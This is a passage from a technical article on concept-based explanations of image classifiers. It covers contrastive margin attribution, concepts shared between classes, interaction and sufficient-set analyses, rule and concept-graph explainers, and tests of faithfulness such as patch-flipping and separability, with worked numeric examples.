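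All eight subspaces in the study matched at least one class, but matching only one class doesn't prove that a concept is specific to it. Suppose a concept has a relevance of 3 in every image of five classes, while its relevance in monarch images is spread evenly between 4 and 5. The pooled 0.85-quantile is then 4.1 and the monarch's 0.75-quantile is 4.75, so the concept matches only "monarch" even though it contributes to all six classes. A match means that a concept is unusually relevant to a class compared with the others. "Shared" in the butterfly study therefore means unusually relevant to two classes, whereas the word usually means contributing to several.

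A threshold that doesn't depend on the other classes would answer that question better. For example, a concept could count as contributing to a class if it supplies at least a tenth of the logit in at least a quarter of the class's images. All six classes could then share a concept. Using shares of the logit would also keep classes with high logits from matching more concepts than the others. The tenth is arbitrary, so it is worth checking whether the result changes with a twentieth or a fifth.

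Chance is a smaller concern. If relevance were unrelated to the class, a given subspace would match a given class about 2 per cent of the time with these numbers of images. Across the 48 combinations of subspace and class, about one should match by chance, and the study found ten matches. One of the ten could still be accidental, and there is no way to tell which from the rule.

### Contributing to a class and deciding between classes

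The butterfly study measured every image against its own class. It shows that white dots raise the "monarch" logit in photographs of monarchs and the "admiral" logit in photographs of admirals. To explain why one photograph is a monarch and not an admiral, one has to compute both logits' concept scores for the same photograph. The scores below are invented:

| Concept | Monarch logit | Admiral logit | Difference |
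|---|---|---|---|
| White dots | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Orange and black bands | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The admiral's red band | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The dots supply two thirds of the monarch logit, so a list of concepts ranked by R_k would put them first. But they supply the same amount to the admiral logit, so they don't affect monarch's margin of 1.5. The bands add 2 points to that margin, and a slight resemblance to the admiral's red band subtracts half a point.

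The same is true of the probabilities. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. With a margin of 1.5, "monarch" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as "admiral". Adding 4 points to both logits leaves this ratio unchanged.

The dots still matter for the classification. Suppose the logit for "cabbage" is 3, with no contribution from the dots. If the contributions simply add up, removing the dots lowers "monarch" to 2 and "admiral" to 0.5, so the network now classifies the butterfly as a cabbage. The dots separate the monarch and the admiral from the other classes, and the bands separate them from each other. Anyone asking which concept was decisive therefore has to name the class they are comparing against, often called the foil.

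Editing the image can also test a margin. In the sled-dog experiment by Herdt and Otero Baguer, one can compute the husky's margin over the malamute as the logarithm of the ratio of their confidences, which for a single image equals the difference between their logits. This margin was 0.72 before the edit, 0.70 with the black control patch and 0.16 with the grass patch. The grass patch thus removed most of the husky's lead, while the control hardly changed it. This effect is much less clear in the separate confidences.

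### Attributing the difference of two logits

Computing such a table takes only a small change to the method for one class. Call the target class t and the foil f. The activations of the image are the same for both classes, and only the context vector changes, because it describes how a particular logit responds. The contribution of concept k to the margin is

R_k(t) − R_k(f) = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀ(c_t − c_f))

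where c_t and c_f are the context vectors for the two logits. With LRP, the steps are:

1. Set the relevance of the target's output unit to its logit, and that of the foil's output unit to minus its logit. Set all other outputs to zero.
2. Run LRP back to the chosen layer and compute the relevance of each concept. Apart from losses to biases, the scores add up to the margin.
3. Filter the relevance one concept at a time and continue to the pixels, as for a single class.

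Because LRP's proportions are the same for both classes, one combined pass gives the same result as subtracting two separate explanations. The same holds for Integrated Gradients, since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. However, both explanations must use the same baseline, rules and set of concepts, so DRSA cannot be fitted separately for each class.

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that when each logit at the last layer is a weighted sum of the same values, the choice between two classes depends only on a single direction, the difference between their weight vectors. In the earlier three-channel example, the weights for "monarch" were (2, −1, −1). If those for "admiral" are (2, −2, −1), the difference is (0, 1, 0), and only channel 2 affects the choice. White dots activate only channel 1, so they add nothing to the margin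 between the two logits. Orange bands activate channels 1 and 2 and account for the whole margin.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies this idea to automatically extracted concepts, using Integrated Gradients. A positive score means the concept favours the target over the foil, and the score's size shows by how much. In the experiments, the concepts come from the target class, although the definition also allows concepts from the foil or a shared set. Using concepts from the target alone could be a poor choice, because a set fitted only to monarchs may have no concept for the admiral's red band. Evidence for "admiral" would then end up in the remainder or in whichever concept overlaps with it.

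The difference between a concept's contributions to the target and the foil also hides the individual contributions. A difference of +2 could come from contributions of 2 to the target and 0 to the foil, of 0 and −2, or of 5 and 3. In the first case the concept supports the target, in the second it counts against the foil, and in the third it supports both. A heatmap that adds up concepts loses information in the same way, so it is better to show both columns next to the difference.

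Averages over many images can also hide opposing contributions. If a concept adds 3 points to the margin in half the images and subtracts 3 in the other half, its mean is zero. *Contrastive Concept Importance* therefore also calculates the mean absolute score, which is 3 in this example. A user can restrict both averages to the images on which the network confused the two classes, where an explanation of the margin is most useful.

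Other methods draw a single contrastive heatmap. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) feeds gradients that represent the difference between two classes into Grad-CAM to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" The white dots can disappear from such a heatmap if they contribute equally to both classes. But the heatmap still sums the contributions of all concepts at each location, so opposing contributions can cancel, as in an ordinary heatmap.

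It also matters how a method removes what the classes have in common. *CASE* (2025) aims to keep only the features that are unique to the target. It takes the target's gradient γ_t and the average gradient γ̄ of the contrast classes, and removes the part of γ_t that points along γ̄:

γ_t − (γ_tᵀγ̄ / |γ̄|²) γ̄

This differs from subtracting one class from the other. With the weights above as gradients, the fraction is 7/9 and the result is (0.44, 0.56, −0.22). Channel 1 keeps a weight of 0.44, although it contributes equally to "monarch" and "admiral". The method removes the direction that the classes share overall, but some of the white dots can remain in the heatmap. Plain subtraction is safer for explaining a margin.

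### Links between the concepts of many classes

Subtracting logits requires a user to know which two classes to compare. With 1,000 classes, it helps to have a program that suggests candidates. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is one such program, built for people without expertise in AI. It cuts the images of each class into segments and groups those with similar activations into concepts. It then drops concepts that have no measurable influence on their class and clusters the rest across all classes. If concepts from two classes end up in the same cluster, the program shows a link between them.

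White fur links the white wolf and the Samoyed, a white dog, in this way, but the white wolf and the fire engine share no concept. Huang and colleagues suggest using the links to investigate mistakes. If the network mistook Samoyeds for wolves, for instance, the reason might be a snowy background that counts towards both classes.

Unlike a joint DRSA fit, this approach doesn't need enough subspaces to cover every class at once. But a link is based on similar activations, and the test of influence, TCAV, measures whether shifting the activations towards a concept would raise the class score. Neither the link nor TCAV shows how many points white fur added to each logit in a particular photograph. The link is a good reason to compute the contributions to a margin, but it can't replace them.

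### Channels that several classes share

Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, looked for shared channels directly. They used Grad-CAM to find the patches that mattered for each prediction, and listed the most active channels in each patch together with the predicted class. They then found groups of channels that often appear with the same class, using a technique that shops use to find products that customers often buy together. A group that appears with several classes is shared.

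In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, channels 1583 and 1634 formed such a group for the Siberian husky, Alaskan malamute, Eskimo dog and Greater Swiss Mountain dog. Other groups combined classes that have little in common. One appeared with patches of fish and ambulances, and a group in VGG16 appeared with artichokes, pineapples, sea anemones and bees. Artichokes and pineapples have similar textures, but it is harder to say what an ambulance shares with a fish. Naming those channels "fish", for example, would be wrong for the ambulance patches.

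To test whether the channels mattered, the researchers switched off those found for a class and measured the accuracy on that class. The table gives the averages over all classes:

| Channels switched off | Average number | Accuracy of VGG16 | Accuracy of ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| Random | 10 | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Found by an earlier method | 5.4 | 50.5% | 69.7% |
| Found by Meynen and colleagues | 10.2 | 45.7% | 68.6% |

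Both methods clearly find channels that matter. Switching off the channels found by the newer method lowers accuracy more, but that method also finds almost twice as many, so the table doesn't show that its choices are better. The table also doesn't test the division into specific and shared channels, because the researchers switched off all the channels found for a class together.

The method selects channels by their activation inside important patches, which isn't the same as their contribution to the classification. A channel could be highly active in photographs of both huskies and malamutes while counting for one breed and against the other. The method would classify this channel as shared, but computing its relevance for both logits would reveal the opposite signs.

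### One unit and several outputs

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) computes the relevance of each unit separately for every output. It applies this method to a network that reads 512-letter DNA sequences and predicts how accessible the DNA is in 12 types of zebrafish cell. The method has so far been evaluated only on DNA models, but the calculations would be the same for an image classifier.

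The researchers remove the shared part by subtracting a unit's average relevance across all outputs from its relevance for each output. In the invented butterfly example, the dots contribute 4 to "monarch", 4 to "admiral" and 0 to "cabbage". The average is 2.67, so the centred scores are 1.33, 1.33 and −2.67. With only "monarch" and "admiral", the average is 4 and both centred scores are zero. The dots therefore help to distinguish "cabbage" from the other two classes, but not "monarch" from "admiral".

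The researchers apply this by testing groups of cell types. A program first checks whether the scores of a unit, or of a cluster of similar units, are related to the measured differences among all 12 types after accounting for the other units in the layer. If so, it repeats the test within smaller groups of related types. The results can show that a unit is relevant to the difference between two groups but not to the differences within either group, which is more informative than labeling the unit "specific" or "shared".

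Unlike the quantile rule, the tests are also designed to limit errors. The researchers capped the chance of any false selection in the whole network at 2.5 per cent, and the method selected 112 of 352 units. Most of the selected units in the first layer were specific to one cell type. In layers 2 to 4, many were shared by related types, such as those of the nervous system. In a simulation where the correct answer was known, ranking units by the average size of their relevance picked at least one wrong unit in almost every run.

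For a selected unit, the researchers draw conditional attribution maps, equivalent to concept heatmaps, starting from the outputs of interest. With an image classifier, a heatmap of the white dots in a monarch photograph could be drawn once for "monarch" and once for "admiral". If both maps mark the same dots with similar scores, the network uses them as evidence for both classes in that photograph. If one map is red and the other blue, the concept separates the two classes even though it is equally present for both.

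With eight concepts and six classes, a separate heatmap for each concept and class would take 48 heatmaps per photograph. The relevance scores R_k take less computation, because six backward passes to the chosen layer, one per class, fill a table with a row for each concept and a column for each class. The user then needs heatmaps only for the concepts whose scores differ between the classes being compared.

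Such a table still describes one photograph. Achtibat and colleagues linked one VGG16 channel to whiskers for "puma" and to web threads for "spider web", but a reader would notice both uses only after the channel appeared in photographs of both classes. A unit shared by two classes represents a shared concept in the ordinary sense only if its most relevant images for each class show the same pattern.

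## Finding out whether concepts are alternatives or needed together

A list of relevance scores shows how much each concept contributed to a class in one photograph. It doesn't show what the classifier would do if one of the concepts were missing. Suppose that white dots and orange bands can each be present or absent, and that three models give these outputs for "monarch":

| | Both needed | Either is enough | Simple sum |
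|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and bands | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dots only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bands only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each concept when both are present | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first model, the output rises only once both concepts are present, so the concept added second gets all the credit, whereas in the second model the concept added first gets it. Each concept comes first in one of the two orders, so its average credit is 0.5 in both models. The two explanations are therefore identical, even though covering the dots lowers the first model's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

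Integrated Gradients also gives each concept a score of 0.5 in both models. If a and b stand for the two concepts, the first model is a × b and the second is a + b − a × b, and each concept's gradient averages 0.5 along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in both. Gradient × Input gives each concept a score of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. This distinguishes the models, but it makes two concepts that are each enough for the classification look irrelevant.

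### Scores for pairs

All four outputs are needed to tell the models apart, and one number can summarise them:

I = f(both) − f(dots only) − f(bands only) + f(neither)

This pair score is 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the simple sum. A positive score means the concepts contribute more together than separately, and a negative score means each can at least partly replace the other. Pairwise attribution computes such a score for every pair of patches or concepts, and higher-order attribution does the same for triples and larger groups.

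A pair score depends on what else is in the picture. Suppose a model needs three concepts at once: dots, bands and the outline of a wing. Without the outline, the pair score of dots and bands is 0, because the output stays at 0 whether or not they are present. With the outline, the pair score is 1. The Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs, averages the two cases and gives 0.5. Only a score for the triple would show that the model needs all three.

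The pair score also depends on whether f is a logit or a probability. Suppose there are only two classes and each concept adds exactly 4 points to the margin of "monarch" over the other class, so the pair score of the margin is 0. If the margin is −2 without either concept, the probabilities are 0.12 with neither concept, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. Their pair score is −0.64, as if the concepts were alternatives. If the margin starts at −6 instead, the probabilities are 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88, and their pair score is +0.64, as if the model needed both concepts. Softmax alone causes this difference, so pair scores are easier to interpret when f is a logit or a margin.

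The number of combinations limits how far one can take this:

| Units | Pairs | Triples | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 28 | 56 | 256 |
| 49 patches (7 × 7) | 1,176 | 18,424 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 196 patches (14 × 14) | 19,110 | 1,235,780 | 10⁵⁹ |

Scoring all pairs of 49 patches against the full photograph takes 1,226 runs of the network: one with no patches removed, 49 with one removed and 1,176 with two removed. Second derivatives cannot replace these runs in a ReLU network, because the logit is piecewise linear and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

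With eight concepts, one can try all 256 combinations. Setting a concept's activations to zero in the virtual layer of Chormai and colleagues removes that concept, and the later layers then compute a new logit.

A single extracted concept may already combine two alternatives, though. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by a group at Oregon State University, describes an early method that compressed a layer into a few features and trained them to reproduce the classifier's output. Suppose pattern A appears in half the photographs of a class, pattern B appears in the other half, and either is enough for the classification. A single feature meaning "A or B" then reproduces the output perfectly, so the training does not require separate features. This happened with downy woodpeckers, where one feature marked the red spot on the head that only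 males have, and a different area in females. The example images may reveal such a merger, but a score for pairs of concepts cannot, because the two patterns now form one concept.

### Searching for sufficient sets of patches

When there are too many combinations to try, a search can concentrate on the promising ones. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) search for small groups of patches that are sufficient for the classification on their own. They divide the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, set all pixels outside a group to zero and run the classifier on the result. A group is a minimal sufficient set if it keeps the class probability at or above 90 per cent of its value for the full photograph and no smaller group within it does.

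They find these sets with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number w of candidates at every step:

1. Compute an ordinary heatmap and start with its w highest-scoring patches as w separate groups.
2. Extend each group by one patch, trying the 15 highest-scoring patches that it does not yet contain. This gives 15 × w candidates.
3. Run the classifier on every candidate and keep the w with the highest class probability.
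4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups reach the 90 per cent threshold.

With w = 15, a round takes 225 runs, while testing every possible group of ten patches would take 8.2 billion. The search took 28 seconds per photograph on average on one graphics card, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM.

The researchers applied the search to a VGG network and ImageNet's validation images. About 80 per cent of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the image area. The table shows how many images had several sets, depending on how much the sets could overlap:

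| Sets found (w = 15) | No patch in common | At most one patch in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

Between two and five separate sets were found in 18 per cent of the images, and in 31 per cent if two sets could share a patch. With w = 3, the figures were 13 and 26 per cent. Even the wider search may miss sets, because it follows a heatmap and rarely tries patches that the heatmap marks as unimportant.

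The article also reports averages of about two and five sets per image, with two and three as the most common numbers. The latter cannot be right if most images had only one set, so the averages are doubtful too. The group's retrospective again puts the share of images with more than one set at about 30 per cent, which agrees with the table.

A structured attention graph displays the result. A program picks three sets that overlap as little as possible and places them at the top. Below each set, it draws the subsets left after removing one patch, with the class probability for each. It repeats this for each subset, stopping at those with a probability below 40 per cent. The sets at the top are alternatives to one another. Within a set, if the probability drops sharply when a patch is removed, the other patches cannot make up for its loss.

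In one example, the network mistook a seashore for a shopping cart because of a fence on the coast. The probability of "shopping cart" was over 83 per cent when the fence and its reflection were both visible, and 52 per cent when only the fence was. The reflection alone was not enough to cause the mistake, so it strengthened the effect of the fence but was not an alternative to it. A heatmap could mark both areas but would not show this difference. In a user study, people given these graphs were better than people given heatmaps at predicting how covering parts of a photograph would affect the classifier.

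Each node in these graphs is a group of image patches. If a group includes a patch of monarch wing, the graph does not show whether the dots or the bands in that patch were needed. One could build the same kind of graph from the eight concepts in a virtual layer, with a group of concepts at each node.

The 90 per cent threshold also makes alternatives easier to find in photographs that the network classifies confidently. If the network gives the full photograph a probability of 0.99, a sufficient set has to reach 0.89, so the log-odds can fall by 2.5. If the probability is 0.30, a set has to reach 0.27, so the log-odds can fall by only 0.15. A network that simply adds up its evidence can therefore have many sufficient sets when a photograph contains more evidence than the threshold requires. Finding several sets shows that the network can do without some of the evidence, but it does not show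 that the network contains anything like a logical "or".

### Compositional and disjunctive networks

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) uses sufficient sets to compare families of networks, and distinguishes two ways they handle missing parts. A compositional network builds up its confidence from many patches, so removing one lowers the probability only a little. A disjunctive network needs just a few patches but can use any of several combinations.

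For each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers counted the sufficient sets and the patches in each set. They then removed patches from the sets one by one and counted the partial groups that still had at least 50 per cent of the full photograph's class probability. Many such groups indicate a compositional network. The table gives the averages for seven of their networks:

| Network | Type | Sets per photograph | Patches per set | Partial groups at 50% or more |
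|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, modern training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

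The numbers of sets are not comparable with those of Shitole and colleagues, who counted only sets that shared at most one patch. The networks differ most clearly in the last column, where Swin-T has 24 times as many partial groups as ResNet50, and ConvNeXt-T has 18 times as many. Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's outputs, reduces the number for DeiT-S to the level of the convolutional networks.

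Each extra patch in a set doubles the number of possible subsets, so larger sets have more partial groups to count. A few photographs with very large sets could raise an average considerably. But ConvNeXt-T's sets are smaller on average than ResNet50's, so average size does not explain the difference between the two models.

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so the contrast cannot come from attention alone. To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with smaller receptive fields, meaning that each unit sees a smaller part of the image. This reduced the number of partial groups by about 40 per cent. They then changed the normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers:

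| Normalisation | ConvNeXt-T, small receptive field | Swin-T, small receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

Layer and group normalisation rescale several channels together, while batch normalisation, which most older convolutional networks use, rescales each channel separately. Batch normalisation lowered the numbers by almost 80 per cent compared with layer normalisation. The researchers suggest that a few very active channels can dominate the classification when each channel is rescaled separately, and they found such channels in the last block of the networks with batch normalisation. They describe this as a tendency that arises in training. The distilled DeiT-S is consistent with that, since it behaves like a convolutional network without batch normalisation.

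The size of the contrast depends on what replaces the missing patches. The figures above come from tests that used a blurred version of the photograph. When the researchers used plain grey instead, Swin-T's number fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T's number was therefore about 6 times ResNet50's, down from 24 times with blur. Swin-T needed larger sets than ResNet50 with blur (8.0 patches versus 7.3) but smaller ones with grey (7.0 versus 7.7), so the ranking by partial groups is more dependable than the claim that transformers need larger sets.

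These networks date from 2014 to 2022. The results are averages, and Jiang and colleagues point out that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular photograph. There is reason to expect a ResNet50 with batch normalisation to lose confidence quickly when part of a sufficient set disappears, but finding out whether it does requires removing the parts. Finding all the partial groups took 30 seconds per photograph for ResNet50 and almost 13 minutes for Swin-T.

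### Rules about positions

Sometimes a class depends on how its parts are arranged. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) present CoReX, which expresses such arrangements as rules. In one example, which distinguishes teapots from vases, a photograph shows a teapot if it contains a spout and a handle that both have positive relevance, and the spout is to the right of the handle.

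CoReX uses CRP to find the most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer and treats each as a concept. It marks each concept's region in the photograph and records how the regions are related, such as whether they overlap, how far apart they are and in which direction one lies from the other. A rule learner then searches for rules that cover the photographs the network assigned to "teapot" and exclude those it assigned to "vase". It picks one teapot, writes the most specific rule that fits it, generalises the rule as far as possible and removes all the teapots it covers. It then repeats this for the remaining teapots. The rule about the spout covers only teapots that face right, so those that face left need another rule.

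The rules are a second model, fitted to the network's outputs. Finzel and colleagues measure how often the two agree using fidelity, the share of photographs for which the rules and the network choose the same class. They conclude that the rules match the network's predictions faithfully, but for teapots and vases they evaluated the rules only on training data. This matters because the rule learner stores any teapot it cannot generalise from as a special case, which reproduces the network's answer for that one photograph without explaining it.

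High fidelity also doesn't show whether concepts are alternatives or needed together. If every teapot in the test has both a spout and a handle, and every vase has neither, the rules "spout and handle" and "spout or handle" have the same fidelity. We can only tell the rules apart using photographs with one part missing. If the dataset has none, someone has to make them by covering the spout or the handle.

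Similarly, a rule about positions can match the network's answers even if the network doesn't use positions. Finzel and colleagues used two architectures that handle position differently. The final layers of VGG16 mix all positions, so they can respond to where a spout is relative to a handle. ResNet50 averages each channel over all positions before it classifies, so moving the "spout" activations in its last layer to the other side of the image would not change the logit. Earlier layers may still have combined the parts into channels that depend on their arrangement. But the rule "spout to the right of handle", written in terms of last-layer channels, could simply describe how people usually photograph teapots.

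Of the datasets Finzel and colleagues used, Picasso is the most suitable for testing such rules. It contains faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in their natural places and faces in which these parts have been swapped at random. Both classes contain the same parts, so a classifier can hardly succeed without using their arrangement. The study's VGG16 reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99 on the test images. A rule about positions is therefore much more plausible for this classifier than for one that distinguishes teapots from vases, where a spout might be enough.

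### Concept graphs

In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) build relations between concepts into a classifier. Their model, G-CBM, starts with an existing convolutional network and keeps its weights fixed. It runs overlapping patches of each photograph through the network and uses non-negative factorisation, as in CRAFT, to find 6 to 16 concepts.

The model then builds a graph for each photograph, with one node per concept. Each node holds an average of the patch activations that gives more weight to patches where the concept is strong and ignores those where it is weak. A graph attention network passes information between all the nodes and then predicts the class. For a photograph of an ambulance, the leading concepts corresponded to chevron-like markings, the side window with the lettering, and the lower part of the vehicle.

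Unlike the rules of CoReX, G-CBM is not trained to imitate the original network's answers. It learns a new classification from the correct labels and reuses only the network's activations. Its explanations therefore describe G-CBM itself. Hossain and colleagues compare it with an ordinary ResNet50 by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen member of a class a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member:

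| Dataset | ResNet50 | G-CBM based on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.891 | 0.923 |
| PH2 (skin lesions) | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| ImageNet (ambulances and recreational vehicles) | 0.980 | 0.983 |

G-CBM did better on all four, which is a good reason to consider it in place of the ResNet50. But the table does not show how often the two models give different answers. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of images can disagree on up to 20 per cent of them if they make their mistakes on different images. Before using G-CBM to explain an existing classifier, one would have to count how often the two agree and check whether they agree for the same reasons.

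The graph connects every concept to every other, so a line between two nodes does not mean that the model found a relation between them. Replacing the attention network with a linear classifier lowered AUC on HAM10000 from 0.923 to 0.850. The attention network therefore helps, but this comparison does not show which concepts depend on each other.

G-CBM displays a score for each individual concept, which measures how strongly the class probability responds to a small change in that concept's node. When either of two concepts is enough for the classification, both scores can be near zero, as in the example of dots and bands, because a small change in one concept makes no difference while the other is present. The model would then rank both concepts as unimportant.

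Pair scores could fill this gap with little computation. Ten concepts require 56 runs of the small attention network, one with all nodes present, one with each node set to zero, and one with each pair set to zero. The same test on the original convolutional network would need a virtual layer for the concepts, and its results could differ because that network combines its activations differently.

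## Checking that the separated concepts are the model's own

Concept heatmaps can add up perfectly even if the concepts are arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two channels and a photograph has two positions, with the activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1). Both channels have a class weight of 1, and the logit is the sum over positions, which is 6. The simplest choice is to treat each channel as a concept. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two other concepts, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and they divide the same logit differently:

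| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rotated concept 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rotated concept 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs sum to 4 at position 1, 2 at position 2 and 6 overall. Conservation holds everywhere, but one explanation has two contributing concepts and the other has only one.

Depending on the angle, the total of one concept can lie anywhere between −0.16 and 6.16, and the other concept receives the rest. The maximum is at about 36 degrees, the direction PRCA would choose. Chormai and colleagues proved that no concept can have a negative score where the context vector is a positive multiple of the activation vector. Position 2 meets this condition, so the negative total of −0.16 comes entirely from position 1. Like a negative PRCA remainder, it may be only a by-product of the chosen directions.

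To find out whether a network works with a particular set of concepts, one has to test something that changes when the axes rotate.

### Removing patches from several maps at once

Patch-flipping tests an ordinary heatmap by removing patches from the image, starting with those the heatmap marks as most relevant, and recording how fast the logit falls. Chormai and colleagues used patches of 16 by 16 pixels and filled each gap with colours from the surrounding pixels. The score is the area under the logit curve, so a lower score means the heatmap ranked the important patches higher. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a VGG16, a random order scored 8.32 and the LRP order scored 5.78.

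The same test works for the heatmap of a single concept, with lower scores being better. For 50 ImageNet classes, the LRP heatmap of the whole VGG16 layer scored 5.97. The heatmap of the top PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.67 for the most relevant channel, 7.92 for the top PCA direction, and 9.28 for a random direction. On NFNet-F0, however, the top PRCA direction scored 3.84, slightly worse than the whole layer's 3.75. On a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, PRCA and PCA scored 3.80 and 3.89, too close to separate with error bars of up to 0.42.

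To test several concept maps together, the researchers gave each map its own removal order. At every step, a program takes the next patches from each map and removes all of them from the same image. If the maps mark different pieces of evidence, the image loses all of these pieces early and the logit falls quickly. The table gives the scores for four concepts per class:

| Concepts | VGG16 with LRP | NFNet-F0 with LRP |
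|---|---|---|
| None (one ordinary heatmap) | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 |
| Channels grouped by Network Dissection | 3.36 | not tested |
| Subspaces fitted to the activations only | 3.20 | 1.96 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 |

The subspaces in the fourth row come from running DRSA with the activation vector instead of the context vector, so the search does not account for how the logit responds. The error bars were at most 0.20 for VGG16 and 0.08 for NFNet-F0.

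On VGG16, random subspaces beat the ordinary heatmap by 1.90, and DRSA beat random subspaces by 1.26. Splitting the layer at random therefore gives three fifths of DRSA's advantage over the ordinary heatmap. Random subspaces rank the patches in somewhat different orders, so their combined removals probably spread over more of the object. A fair test compares a set of concepts with a random set of the same size rather than with a single heatmap.

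Network Dissection shows why the comparison with random subspaces matters. With Shapley values instead of LRP, its named groups scored 3.30 on this VGG16, worse than random subspaces at 2.96. Compared only with the single heatmap, which scored 5.54, the named groups would have looked like a clear success. The Shapley figures come from only ten photographs per class, but the order was the same on a second VGG16.

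On NFNet-F0, random splitting helped little, and the fitted subspaces helped a lot. But DRSA only tied with the subspaces fitted to activations, so taking the logit into account brought no measurable benefit for this network on this test.

Anyone who repeats the test should plot the logit against the number of patches removed, not the number of steps. Four maps that disagree can remove four times as many patches per step as one map, so plotting against steps would make them score better just because they disagree.

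A more basic limit of patch-flipping is that it rewards concepts that lie on different pixels. Suppose a network recognises a basketball by its colour and its outline, and both concept maps rank the same patches in the same order. Using both maps then removes the same patches as using one, so the score does not improve. Pointlessly dividing the ball into upper and lower halves could score better. Chormai and colleagues describe their test as a check for spatially non-overlapping patterns, which suits the court, outfits, faces and ball in a basketball photograph. The test does not show whether a method can separate colour from shape in the red stripe of a flicker.

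### Separability

The same researchers also measured overlap directly from the joint scores. Their separability score is the average over images of

Σ_p max_k R_pk − max_k Σ_p R_pk

The first term adds up the highest concept score at each pixel. The second term is the total score of the concept that contributes most to the whole image. If one concept has the highest score at every pixel, the two terms are equal and separability is zero.

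This happens with models A and B, the two classifiers with identical heatmaps. In model A, the dots contribute 3 and 1 to the two patches and the bands contribute 1 and 1. The highest scores in each patch add up to 3 + 1 = 4, and the dots' total is also 4, so separability is 4 − 4 = 0. Model B has the same scores with dots and bands swapped, so its separability is also 0. A third model, in which dots supply all 4 points of patch 1 and bands supply both points of patch 2, would have a separability of 6 − 4 = 2. Separability is therefore higher for the model whose concepts an ordinary heatmap would already show in separate places, and lowest for models A and B, where a joint explanation adds most.

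Separability also fails to detect the rotation at the start of this section. The original channels and the rotated concepts both score 0.

For real networks, the scores were:

| | VGG16 with LRP | NFNet-F0 with LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | 2.16 | 0.14 |
| Subspaces fitted to the activations only | 5.03 | 1.13 |
| DRSA | 7.24 | 1.94 |

DRSA's maps overlap the least on NFNet-F0, but this did not make the logit fall any sooner in patch-flipping, where DRSA tied. DRSA also has an advantage in this comparison because its objective favours subspaces that are highly relevant in a few places, which tends to produce separate maps.

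A related score, peakness, adds up the highest pixel score of each concept and has the same limit. If the concept maps add up to the ordinary heatmap and all peak at the same pixel, peakness equals the highest value of the ordinary heatmap. It exceeds this value only if the maps peak at different pixels.

Concepts that share pixels need an edit to the image instead, such as one that removes the ball's colour and keeps its outline.

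### Recomputing the output from the explanation

Another approach is to test whether the explanation contains enough information to predict what the network does. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) that most earlier tests of faithfulness don't measure this properly.

Their first objection is that tests such as patch-flipping delete concepts, and nobody knows how to do this cleanly. Replacing pixels with grey or setting activations to zero may leave part of a concept in place or damage neighbouring concepts. The altered input may also be unlike anything the network has seen, in which case the output is poor evidence of how the network treats real photographs. In one study that Kumar and Ahuja cite, researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature from the explanation by changing the model's behaviour on such unrealistic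 inputs.

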